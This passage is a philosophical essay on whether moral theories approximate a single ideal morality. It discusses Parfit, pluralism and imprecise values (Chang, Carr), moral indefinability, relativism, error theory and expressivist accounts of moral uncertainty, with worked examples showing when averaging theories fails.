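In *On What Matters*, Parfit wrote that it would be a tragedy if there were no single true morality, and that conflicting moralities could not all be true. Simon Kirchin, who defends parts of Wolf's criticism, answered that different kinds of theory could all be true if each described some of what is valuable. Parfit agreed that they might all be true, but said he had been writing only about theories that contradict each other.

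This concedes a good deal to Wolf. Suppose a Kantian says that a lie would fail to respect a friend, and a consequentialist says that it would do a lot of good. Both can be right, and they contradict each other only if they also disagree about whether the lie is wrong all things considered. It might be a tragedy if that question had no single answer, but this is no evidence that it has one. Even complete agreement about which acts are wrong wouldn't refute Wolf, since several separate values could favour the same acts.

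### Same verdicts, different explanations

Baumann argues that Parfit faces a dilemma, because it is unclear whether his argument leaves us with three theories or one. If there are three, they agree about which acts are wrong but not about why. Similarly, in the sixteenth century, Ptolemy's and Copernicus's accounts of the planets both fitted the observations but disagreed about what was moving. If moral theories fit every case equally well, and are equally simple and equally plausible in other respects, we have no reason to believe one rather than another. Convergence makes this problem worse, because trolley cases can't help us choose between theories that agree about all of them.

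If only the Triple Theory is left, it needs its own explanation of why acts are wrong. Parfit calls it "only one-third Consequentialist" because it doesn't accept the consequentialist account of why people ought to follow the optimific principles. Baumann answers that this account is what makes a theory consequentialist, so the Triple Theory isn't consequentialist at all. The Triple Theory also implies that most theorists were wrong about what makes acts wrong, so it hardly reconciles their views. Parfit's readers disagreed about which theory had prevailed. The philosopher Charles Larmore thought the Kantian part was the most basic, Herman saw mainly consequentialism, and Scanlon thought contractualism had prevailed.

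An example from Parfit's 2017 replies shows how moral theories can agree about cases and still differ. "The only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4" both necessarily apply to the number 2 and to nothing else, but being the only even prime is not the same as being the positive square root of 4. Similarly, "forbidden by optimific principles" and "forbidden by principles everyone could rationally will" might apply to exactly the same acts and still give different explanations of why those acts are wrong.

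The approximation view requires moral theories to describe the same thing, so that when they differ, at least one of them is wrong about it. They don't have to give the same verdicts, and if they always did, consulting a second theory would never change anyone's decision. Suppose two equally careful climbers each measure the height of the summit they have reached, and get 3,000 and 3,100 metres. The average, 3,050 metres, is probably a better estimate than either measurement if they are on the same mountain. But if they are on different mountains, both measurements could be exactly right, and the average would be wrong for both.

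## If the ideal morality is plural, indeterminate or relative

Wolf's suggestion of a mountain range is only one reason to doubt that there is a single ideal morality to approximate. The ideal morality might leave some options unranked or some questions without a definite answer, differ between societies, or not exist at all. In most of these cases, someone who uses moral theories as evidence would still have something to estimate.

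### Berlin and Chang on conflicting values

In a 1958 lecture, "Two Concepts of Liberty", Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate values, such as liberty, equality and justice. These values conflict, and he thought no single scale could settle every conflict. He didn't consider this relativism, because he thought the values were objective.

If Berlin is right, even the complete moral truth might not rank a gain in liberty against a gain in security. The usual evidence for such gaps in the ranking is that slightly improving one option, as with the banker's extra five cents, doesn't settle the choice. Ruth Chang accepts that evidence but thinks the options can still be compared. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter.

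Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a bad painter, so the two are comparable. Chang imagines a long series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. She thinks such a small difference can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Yet neither seems more creative than the other. They aren't equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Michelangelo still wouldn't be more creative than Mozart. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

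This resembles the ancient argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so even a single grain is a heap. John Broome thinks it is merely vague which of two such options is better. Chang answers that we can settle a vague case arbitrarily, for example by stipulating who counts as bald, whereas someone torn between two careers thinks there is still something to resolve. For the approximation view, it matters little which of them is right, because in either case no single number correctly represents how the two options compare.

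### Estimating a range

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr compares an option's value under an imprecise morality to the latitude of Chile. The most accurate answer is a range, from 17° to 56° south, and giving that range doesn't express uncertainty. Carr represents an imprecise morality by a set of value functions, each of which scores every option in a way the morality allows. One option is better than another only if it scores higher on every function in the set.

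Suppose the ideal morality gives liberty a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and gives the rest to security. The table shows scores for four invented policies.

| Policy | Liberty | Security | Score if liberty has weight 0.4 | Score if liberty has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| S | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

S is the best policy. P is better than R at every weight, but the ranges alone wouldn't show this because they overlap. Neither P nor Q is better than the other, and the same is true of Q and R. Carr illustrates this pattern with a diner torn between a Taiwanese restaurant and an Indian one. A dollar off the Taiwanese meal wouldn't end her hesitation, but she would certainly prefer that meal with the discount to the same meal without it.

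A theory can now be wrong in three ways. If it gives liberty a weight of 0.8, P scores 8.4 and ranks above S, which is an ordinary mistake. If it gives liberty a weight of exactly 0.5, it correctly ranks S first and P above R, but it is falsely precise in making P and Q exactly equal and Q better than R. If it allows any weight from 0 to 1, it is too imprecise to rank S above P.

Averaging still helps with the comparisons that have an answer. One theory with a liberty weight of 0.8 wrongly prefers P to S, and another with a weight of 0.2 wrongly prefers Q to S. Their average weight, 0.5, corrects both mistakes. Averaging doesn't remove the false precision about P and Q, though. The spread between the two theories also doesn't show how wide the true range is, because theories can disagree about a question that has an exact answer or agree on an exact answer where there is none.

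One rule for choosing under imprecision permits any option that comes out best on at least one of the functions. But suppose someone has P and can exchange it for Q, then Q for R. The rule permits the first exchange because Q is at least as good as P if liberty's weight is 0.5 or less. It permits the second because R is at least as good as Q if the weight is 0.5625 or more. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up with R, which is worse than P at every weight. Carr discusses a stricter rule, Caprice, that prevents this by requiring at least one function on which every choice in the sequence is best.

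### Theories that differ in structure

Carr developed this framework for what she calls the hard problem of intertheoretic comparisons, which is how to choose when one theory measures differences between options and another only ranks them. Treating both theories as rankings would ignore the size of the differences in the first. Giving the second theory arbitrary numbers would add claims that aren't part of it. Carr instead represents the second theory by the set of all value functions that rank the options as it does.

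This solution is very permissive. Suppose the first theory scores option A at −83 and option B at 23, and the second only ranks A above B. With 99% credence in the first theory, its weighted lead for B is 0.99 × 106 = 104.94. The second theory, with 1% credence, outweighs this on any function that puts A more than 10,494 ahead of B. The set contains such functions, so the person may choose either option. Carr doubts that any credible theory merely ranks options, and suspects that when this result seems too permissive, the second theory was actually more than a ranking.

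Imprecise theories raise another difficulty, even if they share a unit. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories, each represented by two functions.

| Option | Theory 1, function a | Theory 1, function b | Theory 2, function a | Theory 2, function b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If we pair the two a functions and the two b functions, A's expected score is 4.5 or 0 and B's is 1 or 2, so either option could be best. If we pair each a function with the other theory's b function, A's expected score is 2.5 or 2 and B's is always 1.5, so only A is permissible. It is hard to see what fact about morality could make one pairing correct.

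We could include every possible pairing, but this sometimes loses information. Suppose two theories value self-realization in the same imprecise way, and one of them also values happiness. An option that produces self-realization and happiness should always score higher on the theory that values both, but in some pairings it would score lower.

Carr prefers to start from hypotheses about the options themselves, as she did when she proposed a single unknown utility function. A person could wonder whether an act is bad in one imprecise way or in another that is definitely worse. Carr defines these hypotheses in relation to one another, so there are no separate theories whose functions need pairing. This suits the approximation view, since the person has one target and divides her credence among hypotheses about what it might be like.

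### Moral indefinability

In the online essay *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo argues for a more pervasive gap. He thinks no theory that gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma is as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as philosophers would like. An acceptable theory might leave some important questions unanswered. It might include a vague principle that becomes false however we make it precise, or use one set of principles when few lives are at stake and another when many are, with an arbitrary boundary between them.

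Ngo's main argument is that evolution gave people moral intuitions as reactions to the situations their ancestors faced, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, and nothing ensured that these intuitions would be consistent. For example, people think it is terrible to kill children but fine not to have any. They also think human extinction would be terrible, whether it happened because people died or because nobody was born. Principles that fit the judgement about families tend to conflict with the one about extinction.

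He also argues that many moral concepts have no exact boundaries. No precise definition of being alive settles whether viruses and embryos are alive, and he doubts that anyone will find precise criteria for contentment or boredom. Gamester, in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, similarly notes that there are borderline cases between clearly permissible and clearly impermissible acts. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend at noon. Arriving a minute late doesn't break the promise, but arriving an hour late does. If one theory sets the limit at 10 minutes and another at 20, the average of 15 is no more correct than either, though both theories are still good evidence about the clear cases.

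The natural reply is that conflicting intuitions are a problem with the evidence. A coast has a definite shape even if sailors give contradictory descriptions of it. Ngo recognises that his conclusion is harder to accept for someone who thinks moral claims state facts. If moral claims are more like tastes, indefinability is unsurprising, because nobody expects a simple and precise theory of which foods a person enjoys. He also considers Parfit's view that secular ethics is young and may still make much progress, but sees no principled reason why anyone should be able to complete it.

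Ngo thinks utilitarianism is right that more good things are better, but he doesn't think people should maximize any exact measure of them. This is close to treating utilitarianism as an approximation of a vague target. Its guidance would be useful when an act clearly does more good, but much less useful in extreme cases that depend on an exact definition of welfare. A reader's comment on *Arguments for moral indefinability* suggests that someone who finds so much vagueness unsettling should instead give up the idea that there is only one ethics.

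### Where ideal reflection leads

Some people who doubt that moral facts exist independently of human attitudes still want to say that a person can be wrong about morality. They can define her ideal morality as whatever she would accept after reflecting with full information and no errors of reasoning. Ngo objects that there is no canonical idealised version of a person, and that different interpretations of "idealised" could lead to very different moral beliefs.

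Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox illustrates how this could happen. Each of its three judgements about populations is attractive, but they can't all be true. Suppose a woman accepts each judgement as she meets it unless it contradicts those she has already accepted. She will reject whichever judgement she meets last, so the order determines which of three sets of beliefs she ends up with. Each set is consistent, and she could have full information about all three populations in every case.

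She would do better to consider all three judgements together before rejecting one. But she would then need a rule for choosing which to reject, such as giving up the one she feels least sure of, or the one whose loss leaves the simplest theory. She can't settle this by asking which rule she would choose after ideal reflection, because she doesn't yet know which kind of reflection is ideal. It also wouldn't help much if she followed a rule and then thought it had led her to the truth, because she might think that after following any of them.

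If there are independent moral facts, the different endpoints are different estimates of them, and at least some are mistaken. But if reflection is what makes a morality ideal, the endpoints may be different targets. Michael Smith has argued that the idea of a reason for action presupposes that fully rational people would converge, so if they wouldn't, there are no such reasons. A less drastic response is to treat as settled whatever all the acceptable endpoints have in common. The woman would presumably condemn torturing someone for fun at all three endpoints. The target would again be a set, and theories could still provide evidence about what its members share.

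### More than one true morality

The American philosopher David Wong defends a moderate relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks the purposes of morality include helping people cooperate and giving them worthwhile ways to live. Human nature limits which moralities can serve these purposes. For example, Wong thinks any adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, since people will not keep helping others who never help them. But more than one morality can meet these limits. Some societies give priority to relationships and community, others to individual rights, and Wong thinks moralities of both kinds can be adequate.

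As evidence, he describes what he calls moral ambivalence. Someone who learns how reasonable people came to set different priorities may understand the appeal of those priorities and become less confident that her own are uniquely correct.

One reply is that this is ordinary uncertainty about which side is right. Another is that a single morality can require different things in different circumstances. Supporting elderly parents may matter more where there are no pensions, which explains some of the variation between societies without appealing to relativism. These replies weaken the argument, but they don't show that every difference in priorities can be explained in these ways.

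If Wong is right, a theory can be accurate about one morality and inaccurate about another. Its verdicts might match a rights-centred morality in 90% of cases and a community-centred one in 60%. The average of 75% would not be useful, because each person needs to know how reliable the theory is about the morality that applies to her. Theories could still together provide evidence about the limits that all adequate moralities must respect.

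Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a related problem that doesn't depend on cultural differences. Suppose a community uses the word "right" to decide what to do, just as we do, but applies it to different acts, and the word refers to a different property in their language than in ours. When we call an act wrong and they call it right, both statements can then be true, although we would avoid the act and they would perform it.

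Asking which concept people ought to use doesn't settle the matter, because "ought" is one of our words, and the other community may have its own version of "ought" that supports using its own concept. Eklund doubts that a realist who thinks reality itself favours some ways of acting can be content with this. As a way out, he explores the idea that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Two communities that used a word to guide action in the same way would then be talking about the same property, and if they disagreed about it, at least one would be mistaken. This would restore the single target, but it needs an explanation of how a word's role could fix its reference so completely.

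### If there are no moral facts

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make ordinary moral judgements claim to describe objective requirements, and that no such requirements exist. On his error theory, no act is wrong, including murder. If he is right, no theory that condemns murder can be close to the truth in the way the approximation view requires, because there are no wrong acts for it to identify.

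The thesis *Ethics Without Errors* argues that the universal form of this view is false. Supporters of that form claim that all of morality is mistaken, but they also have to identify some particular error in moral thought, and the thesis finds a tension between the two. The argument doesn't establish that moral facts exist.

Someone who only partly believes the error theory can mostly ignore it when she acts. Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that theories on which nothing matters give no guidance, so a person should be guided by theories on which something does. If she has 60% credence in the error theory, which favours no option over any other, her comparisons depend entirely on the other 40%. Someone who fully believes the error theory could still choose another target, such as rules that help people cooperate or, as in Sotala's version, her own intuitions. Moral theories might help her work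 out what those targets require, though not what is really right.

### Moral doubt without moral beliefs

Expressivists, also called non-cognitivists, think moral judgements express attitudes more like desires than beliefs. On this view, someone who says that lying is wrong is expressing opposition to lying, not describing a fact. This threatens the approach of dividing credence among moral hypotheses, because a desire doesn't seem to come with a credence.

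Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, turns this into an objection to expressivism. As Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, explains the argument, moral judgements vary in three ways:

- Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgement.
- Importance is how good or bad she judges the thing to be.
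- Robustness is how stable her confidence is as she gets new information.

In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) describes someone who is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing innocent people is wrong, but who thinks torture is much worse. Her two judgements have the same certitude but differ in importance. A believer in moral facts can explain this easily, because being confident that an act is wrong is different from believing that it is very wrong. A desire varies in strength and stability. Its stability can represent robustness, but its strength can't represent both certitude and importance.

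Smith considers adding a second desire, so that valuing something means wanting to want it. The strength of one desire could then represent certitude and the strength of the other importance. He objects that the choice of which represents which would be arbitrary. The strength of the second-order desire would also always override the strength of the first, whereas people sometimes act on a faint suspicion because it concerns something very important.

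Lenman's reply adds a belief. On his account, a moral judgement is a desire based on what the person thinks an improved version of herself would want her to do. Certitude is her confidence that this improved self would want it, and importance is how strongly the improved self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to get married. This gives an expressivist something to estimate. But Lenman deliberately leaves open what counts as an improvement, so a Kantian and a religious believer might be estimating the desires of selves improved in quite different ways.

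Other replies use only attitudes. *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli 2012) and a 2019 chapter by Julia Staffel build on Mark Schroeder's idea that a moral judgement consists of being for another attitude, such as blame. Someone who is strongly for blaming liars a little and weakly for blaming meat-eaters a lot would confidently judge lying to be a minor wrong and tentatively judge eating meat to be a serious one. Staffel also considers how far arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability apply to expressivism, which matters because the expected sum treats degrees of confidence as probabilities.

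Ridge thinks expressivists don't need more structure in the desire itself, because they can explain certitude by how a person would bet. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, explains it by how far a person plans to adopt attitudes such as blame. Schwarz criticises a different account, which ties moral beliefs to beliefs about what would be best by people's shared preferences. He argues it would make moral uncertainty impossible for anyone who knew her own beliefs, and suspects people have genuine beliefs about morality.

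Makins thinks Smith overlooked that ordinary desires can be ambivalent. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius wants to look at some corpses and is also disgusted by the idea. A single scale from wanting to look to wanting not to would put him somewhere in the middle, like someone who doesn't care. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring positive and negative attitudes separately, which distinguishes these two people. Makins suggests that moral doubt is ambivalence of this kind. On this view, someone who is strongly for and strongly against eating meat is in doubt, even if she isn't unsure about any fact.

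If Makins is right, weighing moral theories is more like resolving an inner conflict than consulting witnesses. Methods that give each theory a fair share of influence are hard to justify as ways of estimating the truth, but they would make more sense on this view. Makins thinks ambivalence calls for a fundamentally different response from uncertain belief. Replies such as Lenman's, on which a person can be mistaken about what her improved self would want, leave more room for estimation.

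### Why averaging two targets can fail

Suppose a country is deciding what share of their income adult children must pay to support their elderly parents. The right figure is 0% under one morality, because individuals should be free to decide, and 10% under another, because parents have a claim on their children. Under each morality, any law more than 2 percentage points from its figure is wrong. A planner who treats the two figures as estimates of the same quantity would average them and choose 5%, which is wrong under both moralities.

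Whether the average is a bad choice depends on how quickly a policy gets worse as it moves away from the best one. The table shows the total badness of each law according to the two moralities, assuming that we can measure both in the same unit and give them equal weight.

| How bad a law is according to each morality | 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of its distance from the best figure | 100 | 50 | 100 |
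| Distance from the best figure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 if it is more than 2 points away, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

5% is a reasonable compromise if large departures are much worse than small ones, but it is the worst of the three if any substantial departure is about as bad as any other.

The same arithmetic applies to a planner who believes there is one true morality and is sure the right figure is either 0% or 10%. So averaging can be unsafe even if there is one true morality. It is safe when the theories' errors scatter around the truth, so that estimates of 0% and 10% suggest a true figure near 5%.

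The planner should also respond differently to the two situations in which averaging fails. If there is one target, at either 0% or 10%, more research could show which, so it may be worth waiting. If there are two targets, both figures are correct, and more research won't remove the conflict. She could then let each community set its own rate, which would satisfy both moralities as long as neither applies to the other community's members.

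### Whether disagreement shows how many targets there are

The planner might hope to tell these situations apart by watching how disagreement changes as people reflect. Suppose many theories, half from each of two traditions, each give a figure. Their independent errors are typically 5 percentage points, and careful reflection reduces them to 1 point. The table shows the standard deviation of all the figures.

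| Situation | Spread before reflection | Spread after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| One target at 5%, independent errors only | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Two targets, at 0% and 10% | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| One target at 5%, traditions biased by −5 and +5 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| The same, but reflection reduces each bias to 2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

With one target and independent errors, the figures gather around a single point, while two targets produce two clusters that tighten but stay 10 points apart. Persistent clusters are therefore some evidence of two targets. But the third situation produces exactly the same figures with only one target, because each tradition has trained its members to share a bias that reflection doesn't remove.

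The strength of this evidence depends on how often biases survive reflection. Suppose the planner initially thinks one target and two targets are equally likely. She expects persistent clusters 90% of the time if there are two targets and, because biases sometimes survive reflection, 30% of the time if there is one. If she finds persistent clusters, her credence in two targets should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If she thought biases survived reflection 80% of the time, it would rise only to about 53%.

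She can improve on this by looking for the causes of each cluster. If one tradition's figure favours the people who have the most influence in it, a shared bias becomes more likely. She could also ask people who know both traditions well. If most of them come to prefer the same one, regardless of which they grew up in, that suggests a single target, though they may prefer it only because it is richer or more powerful. If they remain torn, as Wong would expect, two targets become more likely. If the clusters merge, that doesn't prove there is one target, since one tradition may have persuaded the other to share its mistakes.
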